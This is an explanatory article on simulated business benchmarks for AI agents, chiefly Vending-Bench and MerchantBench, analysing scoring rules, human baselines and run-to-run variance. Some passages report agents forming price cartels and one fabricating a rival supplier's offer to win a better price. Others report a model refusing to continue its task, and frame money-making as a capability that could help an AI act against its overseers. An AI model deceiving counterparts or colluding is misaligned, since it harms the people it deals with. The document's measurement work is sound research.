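# Human baselines and run-to-run variance in simulated business benchmarks for AI agents

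## How a simulated business produces a score

In a simulated business benchmark, an AI agent runs a small company inside a computer program and is scored on the money it has at the end. The agent combines a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) with an agent framework (software that gives the model tools and some memory and runs it in a loop). One complete pass through the simulation, called a run, covers months or a year of simulated time but takes only hours of real time, so researchers can test the same model on the same business several times and see how much the results vary. They can also have a person run the business and use that person's result as a human baseline for comparison.

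*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) began this line of testing by having language models run a simulated vending machine. The models order drinks and snacks, stock the machine, set prices and pay a small daily fee. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, wanted to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. Each daily task is easy, but doing them all consistently for months is hard. In a 2026 conference talk, also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson recalled that most benchmarks in 2024 posed single questions, and that he and Backlund chose a very simple business because running a whole business looked too hard for the models of the day.

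Others have since built simulated supermarkets, online shops and larger vending businesses on the same plan. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts one agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. Results across this work repeatedly show that a model can earn more than a person on average and still ruin some of its runs over something trivial. Whether the average or the worst run is the better guide to an agent's capacity to keep accumulating resources on its own depends partly on what goes into the score. The original Vending-Bench is the easiest example to follow.

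### One simulated day

Each day begins with a notice of what customers have bought and whether new e-mail has arrived. The model reads it and chooses an action, usually a call to one of its tools. The program carries out the action and adds the result to a running transcript, which the model reads before choosing its next action. This loop makes up most of the agent, which Backlund and Petersson deliberately kept simple because a more elaborate framework might suit some models better than others. If a model replies in ordinary text without calling a tool, the program sends a standard reminder to continue the mission.

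On each turn the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of the transcript, somewhat over 20,000 words (a token is a word or a piece of one). To make up for this, the agent has three places to keep notes: a scratchpad for free text, a store that files each entry under a label, and a database that finds entries by similarity of meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest earner in the paper, wrote itself a long summary every day but never retrieved one, though Backlund and Petersson say the writing itself may have helped it reason.

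If the machine is running low on cola, for example, the agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails one to ask what it sells. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes the supplier's reply overnight using facts about the company from the web, and the agent receives it the next morning. To place an order, the agent must give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods take a few days to arrive, and the agent gets an email when they reach the storeroom.

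Products in the storeroom are not on sale until they are loaded into the machine. The main agent can search, write e-mails and check its storeroom and its money, but it cannot operate the machine directly. Instead, it writes instructions in plain language to a sub-agent, a second language-model agent that stands in for a human worker or a robot. The sub-agent uses its own tools to load products, set prices, collect cash or list the machine's contents, and the main agent can ask it afterwards what it did. The main agent therefore earns nothing from a can of cola until it has found a supplier, ordered correctly, waited for the delivery and sent the sub-agent a usable instruction, and these steps are days apart.

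Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. The agent can also skip to the next morning.

### How the program decides what customers buy

Once a day, the program calculates sales for every product in the machine. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in five steps, which the table works through for one product using invented numbers. The paper does not give the exact formula for the second step, so the example assumes the simplest one, a straight line.

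| Step | What the program does | Invented example: cans of cola | Cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o supplies a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, which the program stores | Elasticity −1.5, reference price $2.00, base sales 10 a day | 10 |
| 2 | The program turns the gap between the agent's price and the reference price into a factor | The agent charges $2.40, or 20% more: 1 − 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.70 | 7.0 |
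| 3 | It multiplies by factors for weekday, month and weather | Saturday 1.2, June 1.1, sunshine 1.25 | 11.6 |
| 4 | It rewards a good variety of products and penalizes too many, with a cut of at most half | A few products too many: 0.9 | 10.4 |
| 5 | It adds random noise, rounds, and limits sales to the stock in the machine | Noise of −0.8 gives 9.6, which rounds to 10, but the machine holds 8 | 8 |

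Price elasticity is the percentage change in unit sales when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −1.5, a 20% price increase reduces unit sales by 30%. If each can costs the agent $1.00 wholesale, selling eight cans at $2.40 brings in $19.20 and leaves $11.20 after the wholesale cost, or $9.20 after the $2.00 daily fee.

In this example, running short of stock loses more money than a moderate pricing error. With plenty of stock and no noise, the price of $2.40 would earn about $14.55 on this Saturday before the fee. The reference price of $2.00 would earn $14.85, and the best possible price, around $2.17, would earn $15.16, so the agent loses only about 60 cents by charging $2.40. The two cans missing from the machine cost it $2.80, and an empty slot would cost it the whole day's earnings from the product. Other elasticities would change these figures, but step 5 limits sales to the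 stock in the machine for every product on every day.

### Bankruptcy and net worth

The agent starts each run with $500. The machine has four rows of three slots, half for small items and half for large ones, and the agent pays a fee of $2 a day for its location. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row, which counts as bankruptcy in Vending-Bench. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Most runs used around 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours.

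The cap applies to messages rather than simulated days, so models do not all get the same amount of simulated time. A model that makes many small checks reaches the cap on an earlier day. OpenAI's o3-mini lasted longest, reaching day 222, or about nine messages a day.

A business can also fail without going bankrupt. An agent that never bought anything could pay the fee from its opening $500 for 250 days, longer than any of these models lasted, and would reach the message cap with less money but still solvent. Another agent might spend the full $500 on stock on the first day, never load the machine, and go bankrupt within two weeks with nearly $500 worth of unsold goods in the storeroom. Both businesses stop working long before the message cap. This is called a collapse, whether or not it ends in bankruptcy.

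The opening balance and daily fee affect the results. Backlund and Petersson varied both for GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker models. It sold far fewer items with an opening balance of $100 and slightly more with $2,500, though the runs differed so much that the authors drew no firm conclusion about the larger balance. A daily fee of $5 ended every run before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because without a recurring cost the model tended to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day.

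The main score is net worth at the end of the run:

net worth = cash in hand + cash still in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price

Suppose an agent finishes a run with $310.00 in hand and $64.50 in the machine's cash box. It also has 120 cans in the storeroom, bought at $1.00 each, and 40 bags of chips in the machine, bought at $0.60 each. The stock counts for $120 plus $24, so net worth is $518.50, a gain of $18.50 on the opening balance. The cans are valued at their purchase price, even though they might sell for $2.40 each.

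Shi and colleagues, who score AutoVend in much the same way, point out that when stock is valued at cost, a purchase turns cash into goods of equal value and leaves the total unchanged. Only later events change it, such as sales, fees or, in their simulation, goods expiring. This is fair to an agent that has just restocked when the run ends, but it also means that hoarding isn't penalized. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run with the highest net worth, the model kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom, so its stock grew. That run did not finish with more cash than the $500 it had started with. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, the two best models, did.

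### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Language-model agents chose the products, prices and suppliers. That experience shaped the second version of the benchmark, released in November 2025.

The new simulation keeps the $500, the $2 fee and the basic task, but makes the business harder to run. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers quote absurd prices or try a bait and switch, and even honest ones negotiate for the best price they can get. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and dissatisfied customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also has better planning tools, including notes and reminders. A machine-written digest of Andon's page, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term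 Business Coherence*, lists two more rules from the agent's instructions. The agent is charged $100 per million output tokens, so longer reasoning costs it money, and its working memory is 69,000 tokens, more than double the original's.

A run now lasts one simulated year, typically 3,000 to 6,000 messages, unless the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten consecutive days. Agents therefore no longer gain an advantage by using fewer messages. They also can't get through the year by doing nothing, because the fees total $730. An idle agent would run out of money on day 250, and the run would end about eleven days later.

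The larger change is in the score. The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after one year. Card payments reach the account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until someone collects it. The closing position above, worth $518.50 under the old rule, would score $310.00 under the new one if the agent left the cash in the machine. Andon Labs made the change so that agents know exactly what to aim for. A competent agent should now sell down its stock as the year closes, which the old rule gave it little reason to do. An agent that hoards stock and goes bankrupt now scores roughly nothing, whereas the old rule would have counted the stock in its storeroom. Dollar figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

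Five runs per model is still the norm, and nearly all the published figures come from Andon Labs. Shi and colleagues list the original Vending-Bench as not open source, so outsiders cannot rerun it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also publishes results on its page *Vending-Bench 2*, but they come from Andon Labs' own leaderboard and are not a second measurement.

### Mean, minimum and spread

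If five runs of one model end at $3,000, $2,600, $2,200, $1,800 and $400 (again, invented figures), the mean is $2,000 and the minimum is $400. Backlund and Petersson rank models by the mean and use the minimum to gauge reliability.

Neither number describes how scattered the runs are. The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation, which expresses how far runs typically lie from their mean. The five runs here differ from the mean by +$1,000, +$600, +$200, −$200 and −$1,600. Squaring these differences makes them all positive and gives the large ones extra weight. The squares add up to 4,000,000. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 1,000,000. This is the standard correction when the runs are only a small sample of those the model might have produced. The square root of 1,000,000 gives a standard deviation of $1,000.

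A standard deviation of $1,000 is large relative to a mean of $2,000, but it would be small relative to the roughly $15,500 that GPT-6 Astra averaged at the top of Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which is 0.50 in the first case and about 0.06 in the second. Because the currency cancels out, researchers can also use it to compare a benchmark in dollars with AutoVend, whose agents start with 40,000 yuan. However, the coefficient depends on whether the score includes starting money, as it does in the first Vending-Bench, where agents open with $500. Subtracting that $500 from each of the five results in the first case leaves the standard deviation at $1,000 but lowers the mean to $1,500, so the coefficient rises to 0.67 although the runs have not changed.

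The $400 run causes most of the spread in this example. Without it, the mean would be $2,400, the standard deviation about $516 and the coefficient of variation 0.22. Including it nearly doubles the standard deviation and lowers the mean by a sixth, so the coefficient of variation more than doubles. The standard deviation alone doesn't show whether the outlier was unusually bad or unusually good. Four poor runs and one excellent one can produce the same figure, which is a reason to look at the minimum as well, and at the individual runs where they are published.

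### Why the test counts money

Andon Labs tested AI for dangerous capabilities before it turned to vending machines. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Backlund said that the company's early work for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, consisted of unpublished evaluations of that kind. In the Vending-Bench paper, Backlund and Petersson argue that acquiring capital and managing resources, which any useful business agent must do, are also necessary in many of the hypothetical scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous.

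The paper does not spell out those scenarios, but the reasoning is easy to infer. A system that acted against the wishes of the people responsible for it would need computing power, services and eventually people to do physical work, all of which money can buy. AI agents have already hired people for benign purposes. Petersson described in his talk how the agents running Andon Labs' real shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. He also said that both businesses were mostly doing badly, which is a reason not to treat simulated profits as a forecast of real ones.

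Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that developers can train models to do well on their benchmark, so a test meant to give warning of a capability may hasten its arrival. They judged the risk worth taking because safety measures can only come in time if somebody is measuring the capability. As Petersson pointed out in the interview, a score in dollars suits that purpose because it has no ceiling. An agent can always earn more, whereas an exam stops separating candidates once they all approach 100 percent.

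The final balance measures an agent's ability to make money but doesn't show how the agent made it. Petersson reported that agents in a competitive version of the simulation had formed price cartels, and that one had invented a rival supplier's offer to get a better price. Nobody had told them to do either. Money made in these ways counts toward the score just as much as money made through good stock-keeping.

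An open-ended score also has no obvious point at which a model has mastered the task. Backlund and Petersson proposed calling the benchmark saturated when models consistently reach a high net worth and the variance between their runs is low.

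## One person against nine models in the first Vending-Bench

To get a human baseline, Backlund and Petersson had one person run the vending machine. The participant took the model's place in a chat interface built for the test, writing the messages and choosing the tools. They had no prior knowledge of the task and, like the models, had to work out how to run the business from the instructions and the results of each action. In five hours, the participant completed 67 simulated days, sold 344 items and increased their net worth from $500 to $844.05.

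The participant tried to negotiate prices with suppliers, bought a wide variety of goods to find out what sold, and used the search engine to look up past sales statistics. They kept suppliers' e-mail addresses and account numbers on the scratchpad. The participant did not discover that sales were better on certain days of the week, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out in its best run. Backlund and Petersson say nothing more about who the participant was, so it is unclear whether this person was good at business.

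### The results of February 2025

Backlund and Petersson compared the person's result with those of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Andon Labs now lists the original benchmark as deprecated, and by September 2026 much later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 led its successor's leaderboard. The old scores are still worth reading closely because they come from the first comparison between models and a person.

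| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean days until sales stopped | Share of run until sales stopped | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 | 82.2% | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 | 80.3% | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67 | 100.0% | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 | 43.8% | 375 | 0 |
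| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 | 73.2% | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 | 42.4% | 89 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 | 12.9% | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 | 55.7% | 104 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 | 50.3% | 258 | 108 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 | 15.8% | 118 | 118 |

Two models beat the person on average, Sonnet by a wide margin and o3-mini by about $63. The other seven fell short, and four of those finished with less than the $500 they had started with. The person's result was higher than every model's worst run. Sonnet's worst, for example, ended at $476 with no sales. But as Backlund and Petersson point out, the person did only one run, while each model did five and so had more chances to do badly.

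In the table, Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean net worth equals its minimum to the cent, and its mean and minimum units sold are also identical. Five runs would hardly ever agree so exactly, so the row probably describes one run, although the paper presents every row as the result of five.

The means also combine successful and unsuccessful runs. Sonnet gained money in three of its five runs. Its five results add up to about $11,090, and the two unsuccessful runs must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three successful ones averaged roughly $3,375, four times the person's result. The same calculation for o3-mini gives an average of about $1,041 across the four runs in which it gained money.

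Gemini 1.5 Flash had the most lopsided results. Backlund and Petersson report that four of its five runs failed within a few days and sold nothing. Those four must also have finished between $476 and $500, so given the model's average, the fifth must have finished between $859 and $955. That run beat the person's $844, even though the model's average is well below it. The average alone would make the model look slightly worse than the person at running the business, but it performed comparably in one run and failed early in the other four.

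### Different lengths of time

The person stopped after five hours, whereas a model could continue until it had used 2,000 messages. Using that many in five hours would have meant one message every nine seconds, counting the program's replies, so the person almost certainly ran out of time long before they would have run out of messages. They were still making sales when they stopped.

Final net worth is an uneven comparison because the person traded for 67 days and most of the models traded for longer. Gain per simulated day is fairer. The person gained $344.05, or $5.14 a day.

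The paper does not list the models' average run lengths, but its two columns on when sales stopped allow an estimate. Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, or 82.2% of the run, which gives an estimated average run of about 124 days (102 ÷ 0.822). Its mean gain of $1,717.93 then comes to $13.84 a day. The figures below use the same calculation for every model. For comparison, they include an agent that does nothing and so only pays the $2 daily fee.

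| | Approximate run length in days | Mean gain or loss per simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 124 | +$13.84 |
| Person | 67 | +$5.14 |
| o3-mini | 107 | +$3.80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 35 | +$2.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | +$1.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97 | +$0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 129 | −$1.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 158 | −$1.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 | −$1.80 |
| Agent that does nothing | any | −$2.00 |
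| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | −$2.04 |

These lengths are approximate because an average of five percentages may not equal the ratio of two averages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sold almost nothing, so nearly all of its mean loss of $126.64 should be daily fees. That sum would pay for 63 days, which is a rough check on the estimate of 62.

Sonnet would still be ahead of the person after allowing for any reasonable error in the estimate. The longest run by any model lasted 222 days. If every Sonnet run had lasted that long, the model would have gained $7.74 a day, which reduces its advantage from five times the person's gain to about 2.7 times.

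The person finished behind o3-mini in net worth but ahead of it in gain per day. The estimate of o3-mini's run length can't explain this, since dividing its gain by only the 86 days before sales stopped still gives just $4.73 a day. The person therefore beat eight of the nine models in gain per day, compared with seven in net worth.

Daily gains are also biased. Every run starts with days of no sales while the agent finds a supplier and waits for a delivery. The person had only 67 days over which to spread that slow start, so the $5.14 probably understates what they were earning per day by the end. But the models' figures include the days after they had stopped selling, which is fair for measuring whole runs but not for measuring skill at selling snacks. Comparing everyone's net worth on day 67 would avoid both problems. Backlund and Petersson plot average net worth day by day but give numbers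 only for the end.

At $5.14 a day, the person would have needed about 335 simulated days to reach Sonnet's average, which would have taken 25 hours of real time at their pace. Most model runs took five to ten hours, so Sonnet was also much faster.

Sonnet's advantage over the person came from sales volume. Unsold stock counts at cost, so the profit on goods sold equals the gain in net worth plus the fees paid. For the person, this comes to about $478 on 344 items, or $1.39 each. Sonnet made about $1.26 an item but sold between 12 and 13 items a day, against the person's five. The person's haggling and experimenting seem to have produced decent margins. GPT-4o mini sold more items in total than the person but earned only about 58 cents on each, which Backlund and Petersson blame on its low prices.

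### How much of the lead was cash

Backlund and Petersson also tracked each agent's cash in hand, and they describe Sonnet as roughly level with the person on that measure, rather than ahead.

A run could have a high net worth but little cash to spend. Sonnet's most valuable run ended with no more than $500 in cash, though its net worth must have been at least the average of the three successful runs, about $3,371. At least 85% of its net worth was therefore in goods or uncollected coins in the machine. The model's habit of reordering products it already had in the storeroom suggests it was mostly goods.

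Valuing unsold stock at cost is defensible, since an agent that was selling steadily could have sold much of it at a profit, given more time. But the machine has only twelve slots, customers buy only so much in a day, and the agent can't spend the value of its stock until it sells it. Sonnet's average is therefore a less reliable measure of acquired capital, which Backlund and Petersson wanted the benchmark to test, than it first appears. The person's total may also have included a good deal of stock, so the cash comparison weakens Sonnet's lead but doesn't show that the person was the better trader.

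The person and the models might have behaved differently under the later rule, which counts only the bank balance, so rescoring the old runs by cash and calling the result a draw would be a mistake.

### Why the lowest score can look respectable

The net worth from a model's worst run is a poor measure of its reliability, because an agent that did nothing for 67 days, the length of the person's run, would still have $366.

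An agent can lose even less by giving up. The clock moves forward only when the agent uses a tool, so a model that only replies in text stays on the same day and pays no further fees. The $476 in Sonnet's worst run is the opening $500 minus twelve daily fees. In that run the agent had concluded that the business was finished, and most of its remaining messages were refusals to continue. It would have scored lower if it had kept waiting for the next morning without selling anything.

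A run that collapses early and completely can therefore produce a higher minimum than one that struggles on for a long time. Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash share the highest minimum of any model, and both got it from a run with no sales. Backlund and Petersson name Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the runners-up to the person on this measure. They leave out Gemini 1.5 Flash, which tied with Sonnet despite failing in four of its five runs.

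Two models near the bottom, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had similar lowest net worths, $265.65 and $264.00, but different sales. GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run, while Haiku sold nothing in at least one. Haiku's largest loss, $236, equals 118 daily fees, which is what an agent would lose by standing idle for that long. On average, Haiku did about as well as an agent that never touched the machine.

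Six of the nine models, including the two that beat the person on average, had at least one run in which they sold nothing. The other three were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, though Gemini 2.0 Pro probably had only one run. None of these three came close to the person's net worth, even though they made sales in every run.

The models also differed in how long they kept selling. Haiku's sales stopped after eight days on average, an eighth of the way through its runs, whereas GPT-4o's lasted 65 days, about half of its runs. The 15-day average for Gemini 1.5 Flash can also mislead, because it combines four runs that barely began with one that lasted much longer. The person's 100% means that they were still selling when the session ended on day 67. Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini all kept selling for longer than that on average, so the person's 100% is partly a result of stopping early.

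### Bankruptcy and the person's own estimate

In discussing the reliability of people, Backlund and Petersson write that "All models had runs where they went bankrupt." This is hard to reconcile with their own results, since a run goes bankrupt only after ten days of unpaid fees and every model's lowest net worth was well above zero. An agent could have gone bankrupt with a positive net worth if it had spent all its cash on stock. But in Sonnet's worst run, by the agent's own count, it had spent $24 on fees and had $476 left, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. If a different Sonnet run did go bankrupt, its unsold stock kept its score at $476 or higher.

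The paper's abstract uses a looser word, saying that all models had runs that "derail". This fits the numbers better, because the usual failure was an agent that had stopped running its business while it still had money in the bank.

Backlund and Petersson accept that they can't compare the spread of human results with the spread of the models' results, because they had only one human run. They still expect people to vary much less, because the participant, when asked, thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they repeated the task.

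The participant was probably right about that, but a person could avoid bankruptcy by doing nothing for 67 simulated days. The estimate doesn't show whether a second attempt would have ended at $600 or at $1,500, and it is the participant's forecast of their own performance after a run that had gone well. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that human variance would not be zero, since Sonnet's best runs show that some successful strategies earn far more than others. A participant who had noticed the busier weekends, or found a cheaper supplier in the first hour, could have finished well ahead of this one.

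A better reason to expect steady results from people is the kind of mistake that ruined the models' runs. Many of these failures began when an agent assumed that a delivery had arrived and then did not recover from the confusion. Backlund and Petersson argue that a person would simply wait for the confirmation e-mail or check the storeroom again later. This is a persuasive reason to think that people would rarely fail completely, but they could still differ a great deal in how much they earned.

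The paper is inconsistent in how confidently it claims that a human's results would vary less than the models'. In the introduction, it refers to "higher variance in the results than a human would have", as if somebody had measured human variance. In the discussion of the results table, it says only that human variance is likely to be much lower, and in the section on the human baseline it states that there is no sample from which to calculate it. The evidence supports only the last wording.

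### From one participant to "humans"

Backlund and Petersson also generalize from their one human participant to people in general. In a passage on memory, they refer back to the results table and write that "humans perform well on Vending-Bench".

xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025. The announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), reports that the model averaged a net worth of $4,694.15 and 4,569 units sold, "vastly outpacing" an earlier Claude model and "humans ($844.05, 344 units)". The human figures came from one person who stopped after 67 days, which the announcement doesn't mention. Because it describes the results as averages across five runs, a reader would naturally assume that the human figures are averages too, perhaps over several people.

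The missing run lengths matter as much as the plural. Andon Labs' founders presented the result at the launch event, which is transcribed as the podcast episode *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). They said that Grok 4 had kept the simulation going for about twice as long as other leading models and had reached about twice the net worth. That works out to roughly the same net worth per day, though Grok 4 is somewhat ahead once the opening $500 is subtracted. They also called its runs "really consistent", which they considered important for real use.

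Nobody on stage mentioned the human result. Musk multiplied the model's average by a million machines to get $4.7 billion a year. That figure counts each machine's opening $500 and any unsold stock as earnings, and treats a run of unspecified length as a year. He was joking about how to pay for xAI's computers, but the calculation shows how easily final net worth can be mistaken for annual income when the simulation's rules aren't mentioned.

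The technology news site The Decoder was more careful in its report on the original paper, *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts*. The report opens by saying that AI sometimes "outperforms humans", but explains that the models had five runs each and that the human baseline came from a single trial. It also describes the five-hour session and the participant's lack of prior knowledge. Even so, it contrasts the models' enormous variance with the person's "steady performance in their single run". The participant may well have been steady from one day to the next, but the models' variance was measured between whole runs, which can't be done for a person who had only one.

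## Later comparisons with people, and an estimate used in place of one

In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), three people each ran a simulated online store for a year. They finished with an average of 217,610 yuan, more than three and a half times the best model's 59,460 yuan. Two models had beaten the one person in the first Vending-Bench. The models in *MerchantBench* were more than a year newer, but none came close to the three people.

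### A year of running an online store

The store in MerchantBench holds no stock. The operator picks products from a catalog, lists them at a chosen price and waits for orders. When a customer orders, the program uses the store's cash to buy the item at the supplier's current price, and the supplier ships it directly to the customer. The catalog contains 98,843 real products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace owned by Alibaba, which employs several of the researchers. Demand for each product follows its actual sales history from June 2025 to May 2026, so demand for products such as electric fans and hot water bags varies by season.

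Each operator starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan security deposit, together a little over $400, and can list at most 50 products at once. Cash is the main limit at first. A store recovers the money it spends on an order only after the goods reach the customer and the payment settles, which can take about 12 days even when nothing goes wrong. With 2,000 yuan, a store selling goods that cost it 40 yuan each can have only 50 orders on the way. If another customer orders, the sale fails and the store pays a 5-yuan fine. A store that earns more early on can take more orders later, so early differences tend to grow.

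Returns, bad reviews, late shipments and stockouts also bring fines of 3 to 8 yuan and lower the store's rating, which affects how many customers it gets. The worst-rated stores get a tenth of the normal traffic, and the best-rated get 20% more than normal. Fines come out of cash first and then out of the deposit. If the deposit runs out, the store closes for good, which is how MerchantBench defines bankruptcy.

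A new product's listing also takes 14 days to reach full exposure, which then falls toward a tenth of that level. The instructions explain the slow start but refer to the later decline only as a "listing lifecycle", so operators have to notice for themselves that old listings sell less.

The score is net assets, meaning cash, the deposit, money spent on orders still in transit and payments due from customers. Because the store never holds stock, an operator can't raise its score by hoarding goods the way Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the first Vending-Bench.

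The program hands control to the operator every 12 simulated hours, or 730 times in the year. The three people, who had never run an online store, worked through the year on a dashboard over five calendar days. At eight hours a day, they would have had a little over three minutes for each period.

Shi, Tao and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two agent frameworks, for a total of 16 configurations and 48 runs. One framework, ReAct, is a minimal loop with only the store's own tools. The other, Hermes, adds code execution, planning and more ways to store what the agent has learned. The researchers also wrote a rule-based program as a baseline. It drops any product that has not sold for a week or whose supplier has a problem, then fills the gap with a product suggested by the daily market report.

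The table compares the people against this program and three of the configurations. Profit per order is the gain on the starting 3,000 yuan divided by the number of orders. The last column gives the share of 12-hour periods in which the operator used at least one tool, measured over its least active 30 days.

| | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Profit per order (yuan) | Tool calls | Periods with activity |
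|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 22.7 | 8,311 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 29.3 | 1,366 | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 15.4 | 4,831 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 38.0 | 7,257 | 99.4% |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 13.4 | 3,236 | 100% |

The best configuration, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 27.3% of the people's average. Six of the 16 configurations finished below the rule-based program, which uses no language model. Qwen3.7-Max's three runs in Hermes differed widely, but even the best of them must have ended below about 106,000 yuan, given their coefficient of variation of 0.55. That run was the most profitable of all 48, so no run reached half the people's average. The tests date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

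It is less clear how much the three people differed, because Shi, Tao and colleagues plot each person's net assets day by day but give only the average of the final results. The reported figure would be the same if one person had only matched Qwen3.7-Max's average and the other two had averaged nearly 297,000 yuan. MerchantBench has three human results, compared with one in the first Vending-Bench, but it still gives no standard deviation for people.

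### Why the people earned more

The people's lead came from volume. They made less on each order than Qwen3.7-Max did, but they handled nearly five times as many orders. About 12.5% of their orders had some problem, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes, and their average store rating of 3.98 was typical of the models. They paid 5,622 yuan in fines, more than twice as much as any model configuration, because they handled so many more orders.

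The people may have done better partly because they kept working, but activity alone can't explain the gap. They used their tools in every 12-hour period of the year, whereas many models did less and less as the months passed. However, GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was almost as active as the people and kept all 50 listings filled, but ended with less than a fifth of their net assets. The rule-based program was also active in every period and earned even less. Qwen3.7-Max earned more than both, although it did nothing in more than three-quarters of the periods in its least active month.

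Another reason may be that GPT-5.6 Sol used larger mark-ups than the people did, since lower prices bring more orders in this simulation. The model kept 51.3% of its sales revenue as profit, so it must have charged on average more than twice what it paid for its goods. The people's margin of 35.3% suggests smaller mark-ups. In Hermes, where the model's margin was 40.2%, it sold more than three times as many items. Shi, Tao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two frameworks differ in other ways.

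The people also changed what they sold as they grew richer. The average purchase price of the products they listed was between 43 and 53 yuan in the first three months and between 59 and 91 yuan in the last three. When expensive products sold badly, the people went back to some cheaper ones that sold faster. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed in much the same price range all year.

The people also followed the seasons better. Shi, Tao and colleagues ranked the whole catalog by demand each month and recorded where each operator's products stood. The people's products averaged around the 56th percentile in June and above the 80th in December and January, while the rule-based program's stayed near the middle. Picking popular products wasn't enough on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 also moved toward products in higher demand, but it cut its range from about 37 products to 12 and its profits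 did not improve.

Popular products can be risky. The people told the researchers that when a product caused too many problems, they removed it and searched for similar keywords to find a replacement for the same customers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 did part of this, at least in the runs the researchers examined, by tracing bad orders to a particular listing and replacing it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds.

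The researchers did not vary these habits separately, so the study can't show how much each one contributed. The habits probably reinforced one another, since better products early on would have brought in cash for more orders and more expensive goods. The people also had an advantage in memory, because both frameworks compress a model's long history into summaries, while a person who has spent five days on a store probably remembers most of what mattered.

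### Two finance professionals in charge of a lender

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, had people and models manage the finances of a consumer lending company for 132 simulated months. Survival is the main test in their benchmark, EnterpriseArena. A run ends with a score of zero as soon as the company's cash falls below zero. This rule is harsher than Vending-Bench's, which gives an agent at least ten days to recover.

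The company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. Each month, the agent can use its tools up to 20 times to check the cash balance, read past accounts, study the market or make a forecast. It then takes only one of three actions: close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for new capital, or pass.

An agent can raise money by selling shares or borrowing, but either request may fail. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later, so an agent that waits until it has almost no cash left is likely to go bankrupt before any money arrives. The wider economy follows the same path in every run, based on real data from 2015 to 2025 with the dates disguised, and conditions become worse for the company after about month 40.

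Runs that last to the end are scored as follows:

score = 5 × revenue over the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

The human baseline comes from two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14. Both completed the simulation, so the human row in the results shows 100% survival. Han and colleagues describe the whole table as five-run averages, but the human figures are consistent with two runs, one per person.

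Because there were only two human results, each can be recovered from the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation of two results equals the difference between them divided by the square root of two. The human scores averaged $152.2 million with a standard deviation of $29.6 million, so they must have been about $131 million and $173 million. The same calculation shows that one professional borrowed nothing and the other borrowed about $152 million. Including share sales, the two raised about $110 million and $304 million.

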